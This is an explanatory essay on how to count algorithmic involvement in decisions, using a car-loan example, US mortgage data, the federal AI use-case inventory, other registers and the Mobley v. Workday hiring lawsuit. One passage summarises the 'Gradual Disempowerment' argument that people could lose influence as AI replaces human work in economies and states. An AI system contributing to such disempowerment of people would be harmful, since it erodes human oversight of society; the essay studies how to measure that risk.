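# Counting systems, decisions or affected people: how to measure the involvement of algorithms in decisions

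## What is being counted, and what is the count for?

An algorithm is involved in a decision when a computed score, flag, ranking or rule makes or shapes it, whether or not a person signs it off. Banks use such outputs to make lending decisions, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and card companies to approve or block payments. The algorithm can be anything from a one-page scoring table to a large machine-learning system.

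One can measure how much a society's decision-making involves algorithms by counting the systems in use, the decisions that pass through them, or the people those decisions affect. These counts can differ by factors of many thousands, and one can rise while another falls, so a figure for "the spread of algorithms" means little unless its unit is clear.

### One loan application

A woman applies to her bank for a car loan. A clerk enters her income, debts and repayment history, and the bank's software scores the risk that she will fall behind on payments. The software also flags that her stated income is higher than the income on her payslip. An underwriter, the employee who decides on applications, sees the score and the flag, calls her, learns that she has a second job and approves the loan.

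The underwriter made the final decision, but the application still counts as a case of algorithmic involvement because the flag prompted the phone call and the score was on his screen when he decided. A definition limited to fully automatic decisions would exclude this loan.

The model is the procedure, trained on past cases or written out as rules, that turned the data about her case into an output. A deployment is one model in use at one institution, so if the bank bought its model from a vendor that also supplies it to 299 other lenders, there is one model and there are 300 deployments. Many official registers, in which public bodies list their AI, use a different unit, the use case, which is a purpose for which an institution uses AI. A state-owned bank might make a single entry, "assessing credit risk", however many models it uses for that purpose.

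A decision step is a score, alert or flag that a system produces on the way to a decision, and the woman's application went through two of them. A decision settles one case about one person or item, and here it was the approval of her loan. Affected people are the individuals subject to at least one decision of the kind in question, each counted once. If the woman had applied to three banks that month, there would have been three decisions and one affected person.

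*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes much the same process in American mortgage lending. The lender enters the application into an automated underwriting system, software that scores the credit risk with statistical models of default and checks whether the loan qualifies for a government-backed programme. The system returns a non-binding recommendation, and an underwriter makes the final decision. The underwriter may refuse a loan that the system accepted, for instance because the applicant's income could not be confirmed or the house was worth less than expected. The underwriter may also approve a loan that the system rejected, if the applicant has a good explanation for a blemish in their credit history.

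One application can go through such programs more than once. BankersOnline's *Reporting loans with two AUS reports*, an answer on a trade site for bank staff, describes a lender that ran the same customer through two systems, hoping for approval from either Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. The official reporting guidance covers this situation. The application would add two to a count of outputs but only one to a count of loan decisions.

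Bhutta and his co-authors studied applications from 2018 and 2019 for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans. Nearly 90 percent had gone through one of three automated systems, which left almost 9 million cases to analyse. Lenders turned down 10 percent of these, and the systems had recommended against 6 percent. Lender and system disagreed on 9 percent. Lenders refused about 7 percent of the applications the systems had accepted and about 60 percent of those they had rejected.

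The 91 percent agreement between underwriters and the software is a poor measure of how far the software decides, because most applications are sound and two parties that each refuse only a few will often agree by chance. With refusal rates of 6 and 10 percent, unrelated verdicts would still match about 85 percent of the time. Underwriters also see much of the same evidence as the software uses, so some of the agreement beyond that level probably comes from the file and would exist without any recommendation. The data do show that the software was involved, since a computed recommendation was on record for nearly nine applications in ten, but a count of processed decisions cannot show how often that recommendation changed the outcome.

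### Why anyone would want the number

The main reason to want such a count is the worry that people may lose their say over how society runs without any single moment at which they lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument most fully. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without human work and judgement. A ministry, for example, needs officials, who read the rules with some discretion and can refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer depend on people, and deliberate steering weakens too because people have less to bargain with. This can happen without any machine escaping human control, because firms and governments only have to follow their ordinary incentives each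 time they decide what to buy.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't include a measurement of how far the process has gone. Kulveit and his co-authors accept this gap, and measurement is one of the four kinds of response they call for. They propose, for example, tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. The car loan shows why that is difficult. The flag may have prompted the underwriter to ask a question he would otherwise have missed, in which case the algorithm made his judgement better informed. Or he may approve whatever scores well and ring only the people the software flags, in which case much of the judgement has moved to whoever set the threshold. Either case would appear in the statistics as one processed decision.

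A count can therefore serve at most as an indicator, a figure tracked over time in place of something nobody can measure directly. In *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) call the link between a concept and the data meant to capture it a measurement model, and they ask researchers to state and test the assumptions behind that link before using the results. They name credit scoring among the high-stakes areas where algorithms now have a tangible influence, and they warn that algorithmic and human behaviour shape each other so closely that the two are difficult to separate. In counts of algorithmic involvement, the concept is the influence that people keep over decisions, and the data are tallies of systems, cases or individuals. The choice among those tallies is one of the assumptions researchers need to defend.

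The choice of what to count is easy to overlook. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, says that "a small amount" of decision-making has already passed to software for product recommendation, trading and logistics, while individual people still guide most economic activity. Nobody can check this claim without knowing the unit. It may well have been right by economic weight when the paper was written, but it is doubtful by number of separate choices, because a large online shop computes new recommendations whenever a customer opens a page, and its managers settle far fewer questions in a day.

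### An invented country

Real data rarely include all the counts for the same place and period, so the example here is an invented country of 1 million adults, with figures simple enough to work through by hand.

In one year, the country's 500 lenders receive 2,000 loan applications each, or 1 million in total. Three hundred of the lenders use the same vendor's model. They handle 600,000 applications from 200,000 people, an average of three per person. Public agencies make 500,000 decisions about benefits. Fifty agencies each use their own model for 1,000 decisions about 1,000 different people, and nobody appears at more than one of these agencies. A single system screens 500 million card payments by 900,000 people. For now, each payment it passes or blocks counts as one decision. Humans alone make all other decisions in the country.

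| Field | Models | Deployments | Processed decisions | People reached in that field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1 | 300 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Benefits | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Card payments | 1 | 1 | 500,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 52 | 351 | 500,650,000 | (not a simple sum) |

The last column has no total because the same person can hold a card, ask for a loan and claim a benefit. Adding the three figures would give 1.15 million people in a country with only 1 million adults.

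The benefit agencies own 50 of the 52 models (96 percent), but account for 50 of the 351 deployments (14 percent) and 50,000 of the 500,650,000 processed decisions (0.01 percent). All three counts are correct, but an inspector's priorities would depend on which one she used. If she went by models, she would spend nearly all her time on benefits. If she went by deployments, she would turn to the lenders, who have 85 percent of them, and if she went by processed decisions, she would look only at card payments.

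The counts can also move in different directions over time. Suppose the 50 agencies drop their own models, buy a common one and use it for all 500,000 benefit decisions. The number of models falls from 52 to 3, deployments stay at 351, and the number of benefit decisions that pass through a model rises tenfold. Someone who tracked only the number of models would report a sharp fall in the country's use of algorithms, even though every benefit claimant now faced one.

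### A count needs a denominator

Everything in the table is a count. A share is a count divided by the total it belongs to, the denominator. The vendor's model processes 600,000 of the 1 million loan applications that lenders receive, so its share of loan decisions is 60 percent. If lenders received 6 million applications, the same count would be a share of 10 percent. A person who wants to know how much of lending still rests with people alone needs the share, which can't be calculated from the count without the total.

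The table cannot show what fraction of decisions involve an algorithm either. It lists only the places where an algorithm is used, so it omits the 400,000 loan applications and 450,000 benefit decisions that humans settle unaided. Official registers of AI have the same limitation. Even a register of every system in the country would not let a reader work out this fraction, because nobody files an entry for a decision made without a system.

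A count of decisions involving algorithms can mislead when the total number of decisions changes, as US mortgage applications illustrate. According to NCRC (2026), a US coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, lenders received 26.2 million applications in 2021, when interest rates were at historic lows, and 13.5 million in 2025. Suppose automated systems handled 90 percent of applications in both years, roughly the share in 2018 and 2019 for the narrower group of loans that Bhutta and his co-authors examined. The number of applications involving algorithms would have fallen from about 23.6 million to about 12.2 million. A reader of those figures might wrongly conclude that lenders were relying less on algorithms, when only the number of applications had fallen.

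Research on accidents and harms from AI has met the same obstacle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases of AI incidents can't be used to measure risk unless we also know how common the systems are and what share of incidents is reported. In its case study of self-driving vehicles, incidents can be measured per distance travelled because companies are required to report that distance.

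Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising number of incidents can come from more diligent reporting, wider use, or more harm per use. Separating these causes requires knowing how much use there is, and the public rarely knows how many decisions are automated. They propose that every monitoring question specify four things: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. They designed this format for harms, but it works just as well for measuring the involvement of algorithms in decisions. For example, "How widespread is algorithmic lending?" becomes "Of the people who apply for a loan each year, how many have an application scored by a model?"

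In the invented country, the vendor's model scored applications from 200,000 people. The number of distinct people who applied for any loan is unknown, because the example gives 400,000 applications at the other lenders but not how many people made them. The share of loan applicants therefore can't be calculated, even though the share of loan decisions is 60 percent. Each unit needs its own denominator, because a total for decisions can't be used as a total for people.

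Mortgages are unusual because the same dataset gives both the number of applications assessed with an automated system and the total number of applications. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American lenders report each application individually, including those they refuse. Since 2018 they have also had to report which automated system they used, if any, and its result. The data exist because of a long effort to fight discrimination in lending, as Bhutta and colleagues note, and were not designed to count algorithms. The collection continues, and the council of US federal bank regulators has published the loan-level records of 4,782 institutions for 2025 (FFIEC, 2026).

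Even this record is incomplete. Small lenders don't have to fill in the newer fields, and the economists excluded applications that the borrower withdrew or never completed. Before any application is made, a loan officer or an online tool may also run a quick check and discourage someone with a low credit score from going further. If an algorithm turns a person away at that point, the event is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, but the resulting share still looks exact.

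Where no such file exists, researchers have to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues rank the ways to estimate both harm and exposure. They put direct measurement from an authoritative source first, then a figure pieced together from partial sources, such as a census combined with a survey, and then a range from experts. If the top of the experts' range is more than 100 times the bottom, they recommend giving no estimate and reporting that as the finding. The rule seems sound for shares of decisions too. It would allow a share for American mortgages, reported with the gaps described above, but probably not a share of all decisions in a society, because nobody has a list of those decisions or an agreed way to tell where one stops and the next begins.

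## What do registers of AI systems count?

Many governments keep lists of their AI systems, and claims about how fast the public sector is adopting AI often rest on them. The US federal government publishes one every year. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, which news reports described as growth of nearly 70 percent or of 105 percent, depending on which figure they used for 2024.

### What an entry is

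The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, writes the rules for the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. One model that serves two purposes can therefore have two entries.

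Agencies must list use cases at four stages. In pre-deployment, the agency is still developing or buying the AI, and in a pilot, it is testing the AI on a limited scale. A deployed use case is in regular operation. A retired use case is one from the previous inventory that the agency has since stopped using or developing, and it stays on the list for one more year.

The headline total for 2025 is closer to a count of projects than of working systems. About 9 percent of the entries were retired, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. The Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts nearly 60 percent of the entries with a known stage in pre-deployment or pilot. If the two percentages can be combined, about a third of the entries, perhaps 1,100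 to 1,200, describe AI in regular use.

The inventory also leaves a good deal out. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file one, other agencies omit AI in national security systems, and most basic and applied research is exempt. Agencies may withhold some entries from the public version where the law allows it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the governing memo from OMB, defines AI to exclude systems that run only on rules written by people, so agencies omit those too. A program that refuses a benefit to everyone above a fixed income is an algorithm involved in a decision, yet no agency has to list it. A very small statistical model belongs on the list, however, because no system is too simple to qualify under the memo.

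An annual list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI's part of the inventory, posted in January 2026, had 50 use cases. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer later told a conference it had 139 approved use cases, and that a spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next inventory. Some of the difference may not be growth, because the FBI doesn't have to publish every use it approves.

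### Two figures for 2024

The 105 percent figure comes from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, which compared the new total of 3,611 with 1,757 entries for 2024. FedScoop and Brookings compared it with 2,133. The arithmetic is right in both cases, since 3,611 is about 105 percent more than 1,757 and about 69 percent more than 2,133.

Both baselines come from the same inventory at different dates. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 entries from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline. OMB said it would process updates on a rolling basis, and its table of agencies did not yet include the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports the total after the late submissions, 2,133 entries from 41 agencies.

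The Justice Department probably explains most of the difference of 376. Brookings gives a total of 1,103 entries in 2024 for the five agencies with the most. Four of the five had 863 between them, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. That leaves about 240 for Justice. The department listed 314 use cases in 2025, and anyone who measures growth from 1,757 counts all 314 as new.

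The better figure for growth is therefore 69 percent, because it compares two full collections. The choice of 2024 version matters even more for the riskier uses. The early version labeled 227 entries as affecting rights or safety, and the later version labeled 351. In 2025, agencies applied the successor to that label to 445 entries, 96 percent more than in the early version and 27 percent more than in the later one.

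### NASA's 407 additional entries

Even the better figure mixes new uses of AI with new reporting. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and these 407 extra entries are about 28 percent of the government's total increase of 1,478. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had made no major change to its strategy or its use of AI. She attributed the rise to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the previous year's submission, and said the new list included research and development work that NASA had not reported before.

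NASA's web pages reflect the change. For 2024, NASA's *AI Inventory* described the list as projects using AI tools developed in-house. The current version describes projects in which the agency uses AI for research and to create tools and models for public benefit. The research exemption is hard to apply because it covers basic and applied research but not research meant to produce a particular application for the agency. A telescope team that trains a model to sort images could reasonably classify its work as either exempt or not exempt.

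The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has had similar swings. GAO reported 178 entries for it in 2023 and 79 in 2024, and in 2025 it had 340. The department attributed its 2023 increase to a clarification of what counted as research and development. It is unlikely to have given up more than half of its AI in 2024 and then more than quadrupled what was left.

Excluding NASA, the government's total rose by 51 percent, from 2,115 to 3,186. Excluding both NASA and Energy, it rose by 40 percent. These lower figures don't measure the true growth either, because some of Energy's new entries may well describe new uses and other agencies may also have changed how they report. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that better reporting, more use and NASA probably all contributed to the increase.

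Tracking each use case from year to year could in principle settle the matter, but several agencies give their entries no unique identifier, and OMB dropped the identifiers from its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Wirtschafter therefore had to match entries by agency and name, and found just over 1,000 pairs, about half of the 2024 list. The other half includes uses that agencies ended and uses that they renamed, and there is no reliable way to tell them apart from the published data.

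### The "high-impact" label

One field in the inventory does relate to decisions about people. Agencies must state whether each use case is "high-impact". Of the 445 that are, which make up 12 percent of the total, 215 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under Vought's memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights, health, or access to credit, housing or government services. The agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies that want to avoid this work therefore have a reason not to label a use case high-impact.

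Under the memo, a system can be high-impact even with human oversight, but the memo doesn't specify how much weight an output must carry to be a principal basis for a decision. Suppose a federal lender had handled the car loan in the opening example, which the underwriter approved after a flag led him to phone the applicant. The lender could argue that the call was the principal basis for approval and the flag only prompted it. It could also argue that the underwriter would never have called without the flag, and that the score gave him most of his reason to approve. The loan involved an algorithm on either reading, but the system would be high-impact only on the second.

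The Biden administration had used a wider test, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Among the entries that Wirtschafter could match across the two years, 175 kept a high-risk label under the new test, 32 lost it and eight gained it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include machine-learning tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first.

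The memo also presumes AI to be high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, including predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, detecting fraud in government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks that a use case on this list doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing. The 2025 inventory has 110 entries marked "presumed high-impact but determined not". Many agencies again cited the principal-basis test, which Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

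Her criticism seems right about counting, because offices within one department have already applied the test differently. At the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked use cases as not high-impact when their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, according to Brookings. Customs and Border Protection marked comparable ones as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. The 110 may also undercount borderline cases. The presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can apply the test first, conclude that the presumption doesn't apply, and file an ordinary entry.

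### No field for volume

Some of the most widely used AI adds little to the total. OMB lists 20 common uses of commercial software that an agency may report collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and sorting incoming email. If a use occurs in many offices, the agency can report it once, so a chatbot that 50,000 civil servants use every day could be one line on a separate form. But a high-impact use always needs its own entry.

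Agencies list these common uses separately. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for instance, has one file for individual use cases and another for consolidated ones. The second file of the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* also gives an estimated number of licences for each category. A licence count indicates roughly how many staff could be using a tool, but not how often or for what.

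Agencies have drawn the line between the two lists in different places. Government Executive found that 102 use cases in the inventory run on some version of a single product, Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Wirtschafter learned from interviews with federal employees that some agencies had listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, sometimes more than once, while others had left them out.

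For each use case, OMB's form has fields for the name, the agency and bureau, the stage, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the start date, the vendor, the data behind the model and whether the AI involves personal information. Agencies must answer further questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals for deployed high-impact uses. The form has no field for the number of cases the system handles or the number of people those cases concern, though an agency could volunteer either number in a free-text box.

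The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, has about 33 entries, 17 of them for benefits processing or service delivery. NASA has almost thirteen times as many entries in total. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many people an agency's AI reaches.

### Other registers, other units

The Dutch government's algorithm register is broader than the American inventory. It can include calculations that follow fixed rules as well as AI, so the program that refuses a benefit above a certain income could appear there. Each entry describes an algorithm that a particular public body uses, and several municipalities that buy the same product can each publish an entry for it. Public bodies have published entries largely out of political commitment, without a general legal duty, so differences in the number of entries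 partly reflect how willing each body is to publish.

British government departments publish an algorithmic transparency record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. That threshold is close to the Biden administration's and easier to meet than the principal-basis test. The British template also covers how often and on what scale the department uses the tool. Departments answer in their own words, and one might give cases per month while another gives the number of staff with access, so the answers can't be added up as they are. But a reader interested in a particular tool may find a usage figure that is not on the American form.

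The database set up under the European Union's AI Act mainly counts products. Companies must register the high-risk AI systems they supply, and public authorities that use such systems must register their use. Private users such as banks don't have to register theirs. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the database can't yet provide a meaningful total.

These rules would produce different counts in the invented country, which has 300 lenders using one vendor's model, 50 benefit agencies with a model each, and a single system that screens card payments. An inventory on the American pattern would have 50 entries, all for benefits, because it covers only government. A Dutch-style register would list the same 50, plus any fixed-rule programs the agencies chose to publish. Under the EU's rules, the lending model would appear once, however many lenders used it, alongside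 the 50 benefit models and the agencies' registrations of their own use. The payment system, which handles more than 99.8 percent of the country's algorithmically processed decisions, would probably appear in none of these registers, since the EU's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud.

### What a list of systems is good for

A register shows that a system exists, which office is responsible for it, who supplied it and what it is supposed to do. The federal form also has a field for an email address. Without a register, a journalist or a member of Congress would have to guess that a system exists before asking about it.

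The Justice Department's PATTERN tool predicts the risk that federal inmates will reoffend, and past reporting has linked it to decisions about early release. Two offices in the department listed what appears to be the same tool, one as high-impact and the other as not, and Brookings could point out the conflict because both entries were public. Its study also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact use cases lacked some of the required information about risk management. An inspector can act on findings like these without knowing how many inmates the tool scores, and she can ask the office listed in the register for that number.

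These counts depend on agencies listing the systems they use. FedScoop heard a NASA official describe Holy Grail, an AI tool that gathers data for flight controllers, but found no entry with that name when it searched the agency's inventory. The tool may be listed under another description, but an outsider can't easily check.

Self-reporting can fail badly, as it did in California. A 2023 state law required the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. The law covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a system can count even if a person always makes the decision. The department asked the state's agencies about their systems and reported that they had none that qualified.

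Yet the state's unemployment office had relied on such screening a few years earlier. Around the turn of 2021, it stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims after a contractor's software marked them as suspicious. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, later reported that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The answer of "none" is hard to believe for a government that pays benefits, runs prisons and licenses professionals, and the department had relied on the agencies to classify their own systems. The answer may still have been true when the agencies gave it, because the law covers current and planned systems and the office could have stopped the screening by then. But even a complete list might have had only one entry for the software that held up payments on 1.1 million claims.

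## Is one vendor's model used by hundreds of institutions one system or hundreds?

In the invented country, 300 lenders score loan applications with the same vendor's model. An official counting their systems could report one, 300 or several other totals, each correct under some definition of a system.

### Five ways to count the same software

Counting by model gives one system, because the lenders all use the same trained procedure to turn applicants' data into scores. If the vendor releases an update and only half the lenders install it, two versions are in use, and the same applicant could get different scores from two lenders that name the same vendor.

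A count by product depends on how the vendor packages its software. If the vendor adds a second model to flag incomes that look too high, and sells both models as one product, the count stays at one.

Each lender also chooses its own settings for the software. One might approve applicants who score above 620, while another requires 660. A count of configured deployments treats each lender's setup as separate, which gives 300 for the credit model. Once every lender also turns on the income check, that count rises to 600, while the count of institutions stays at 300.

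The total for one vendor and 300 lenders can therefore be anything from 1 to 600. Each figure has a use. An engineer who finds a fault in an update needs to know which lenders run that version, and a regulator who thinks a cut-off is too strict has to contact the lender that chose it. But a total makes no sense if it combines entries counted in different ways, such as one from the vendor's product list and 300 from the lenders' own lists.

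### Mobley v. Workday

The same disagreement is central to an American lawsuit about hiring software. Workday sells a platform that employers use to receive and process job applications, and some of its features use AI to compare applicants with a vacancy. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at employers that use the platform, and that he was rejected every time.

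Mobley argues that the AI features have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage people of a certain race or age, or people with disabilities, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday denies this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a company spokesperson said that the tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of hiring.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, a lawsuit that others in the same position can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". No court has yet ruled on whether the features discriminate.

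### What the 1.1 billion rejections include

Workday opposed sending notice of the lawsuit to such a large group. It told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its software during the period, and that a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Judge Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the collective's definition. Workday also had a reason to make the group look unmanageable. "Hundreds of millions" is too high for a count of individual Americans in the age group, since fewer than 200 million are 40 or older.

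Workday's figure of 1.1 billion counts rejections on its platform but doesn't show how many involved AI. Candidate Skills Match, one of the features in dispute, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off, and if a recruiter then reads a CV and rejects the applicant, that rejection still counts towards the 1.1 billion. When the feature is on, a recruiter may reject someone for a reason unrelated to the rating, such as a missing licence.

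The definition of the collective excludes some of these cases. It includes applicants only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was something other than a recommendation to hire. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the application automatically. Applicants can be included even if the employer didn't rely on the score.

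The definition also leaves out some cases that involved an algorithm. Judge Lin reasoned that if the software only applies criteria the employer chose, Workday's role is no different from that of a spreadsheet the employer uses to sort applicants, and those applicants fall outside the collective. But a full count of algorithmic involvement in hiring would include a fixed rule that rejects everyone without a degree.

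Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants named the employers they had applied to, and an administrator checked whether any were on a list of customers that had used Workday's AI features. Anyone with a match could join without showing that AI had rejected them. The lawyers would find out later from the employers whether the AI had recommended that person.

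Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The number also depends on publicity, because the court had the plaintiffs advertise the case on social media rather than on Workday's platform.

According to the filings, more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. This figure includes all customers, whether or not they have switched on the disputed features. Workday says the plaintiffs' statements to the court describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of these features and to nearly 500 that had not, and that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. If Workday is right, fewer than one in five of these employers had enabled any of the features.

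That proportion can't be applied to the 1.1 billion rejections. These employers may not resemble Workday's other customers, because they are the ones a group of plaintiffs named. Those with AI screening may also receive far more applications than the rest. As Bot Mutiny points out, the November filings don't give the number of applicants the software rejected.

### One policy or three features

Mobley's side needs the AI features to be similar enough for a single case. In May 2025, Judge Lin accepted that he had plausibly described "a unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a single question whose answer will be the same for the whole group.

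Workday objected that employers choose whether to use the AI and that its effects could vary between employers. Judge Lin replied that the collective already leaves out applicants to employers that had the AI switched off. On the varying effects, she cited a case about promotions at Costco, in which another judge had accepted nationwide statistics even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination.

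In July 2025, Judge Lin ruled that the collective also included people whom HiredScore's features had scored or screened. Workday had bought HiredScore, a company with its own AI for recruiters, in April 2024, more than a year after the lawsuit began. HR Dive reports that Workday called HiredScore "a separate product" on a separate technology platform, which could run with any applicant tracking software. Judge Lin left the differences between the products to a later stage, according to the case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

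The features work differently, as PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* describes. Candidate Skills Match focuses on skills. Spotlight, which came from HiredScore, also uses job title, location, years of experience and education. HiredScore's other feature, Fetch, searches current employees and past applicants for people who might suit another vacancy, so it covers a different set of people from the other two.

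Workday relied on these differences in November 2026. It argued that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. It also said that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the software's role job by job.

The plaintiffs had taken the opposite view in September, when they asked to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability on behalf of whole classes of applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs argued that Workday gave all its customers the same screening architecture, so a court could decide once for everyone whether that architecture discriminates.

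Judge Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and her other recent rulings leave the question open. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from California. That reasoning treats the software as run from one place, but it doesn't settle whether the features are alike. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on a separate point about federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

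The May 2025 order is weak evidence that Workday's features form one system. At that stage a judge asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible, and the only consequence is that other applicants receive notice of the case. Judge Lin wrote that Workday could later present evidence that its AI does not operate in a unified way. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth also criticises the court for using the term "AI recommendation system" through most of an opinion without defining it.

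Workday's account is also one party's argument, though its purchase of HiredScore supports the claim that two companies built the features. But a win for Workday in March would not mean that its customers use 11,500 different systems. Hundreds of employers can use the same model and still need separate trials, for instance because their recruiters rely on it to different degrees.

### What makes two deployments the same

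Unlike a court deciding whether claims belong together, someone counting systems can look at the procedure itself. Two deployments share a model if they would produce the same output from the same data about a case.

Lenders that apply different cut-offs to the same score are still using one model. An applicant who scores 640 will get a loan from a lender with a cut-off of 620 and a refusal from one with a cut-off of 660, but if the model scores people with irregular incomes too low, it does so at both lenders. Employers that use Candidate Skills Match with different job postings are also using one model. It compares a CV with whatever posting the employer wrote, so the posting is part of the input.

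Training on each customer's own data creates separate models. Mobley alleges that another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, can learn which groups of applicants an employer disfavours and recommend them less often. If he is right, two employers could receive opposite recommendations about the same person, and there could be as many models as employers using the feature. Workday told the court that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but it offered no evidence for this.

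By this definition, the three features in the November filings are at least three models, because they use different information and, by Workday's account, different training data. The number of deployments depends on how many customers switched on each feature. The court ordered Workday to supply a list of the employers that had used the features, so in principle someone could count the deployments.

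One direct check is to run the same applications through two deployments. They are one model if the scores match, and should count as two if they rank the applicants very differently. An update that changes one score in a thousand hardly makes a new model, and one that changes half of them clearly does. There is no natural dividing line between these cases, so whoever does the counting has to choose a threshold and publish it.

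### The Copilot entries

A list of products might have one line for Workday's recruiting software and leave out all the employers that use it. The US federal inventory has the opposite problem, because it lists one product, Copilot, in 102 entries. Government Executive found another 25 entries that use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. If each of these two products had a single entry, and no entry used both, the total would fall by only about 3 percent, from 3,611 to 3,486, so their repeated entries do little to inflate it.

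Calling the 102 entries one system would go too far. Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products, including an office assistant and a programming tool. A general assistant's output also depends on the instructions each office gives it. If one office has Copilot summarise meeting notes and another has it sort complaints from the public, they are using the same product for different procedures.

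The inventory counts purposes, so separate entries for these two offices are correct and would mislead only a reader who took them for 102 independent systems. The inventory also has 25 separate entries for Claude, but a single order applied to all of them. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

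### The effective number

Even a count that gets sameness right gives a model that processes 600,000 applications the same weight as one that processes ten. The effective number takes size into account. It is the number of equal-sized sources that would give the same concentration as the unequal ones observed. To calculate it, take each source's share of all decisions, square the shares, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result:

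effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first source's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. The sum of the squares is the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same source. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

Suppose first that people make all the decisions at the invented country's 500 lenders, and that each lender counts as one source of judgement. Each lender handles 0.2 percent of the applications, a share of 0.002. The square of that share is 0.000004, and the 500 squares add up to 0.002. Dividing 1 by 0.002 gives 500, as it should for 500 equal sources.

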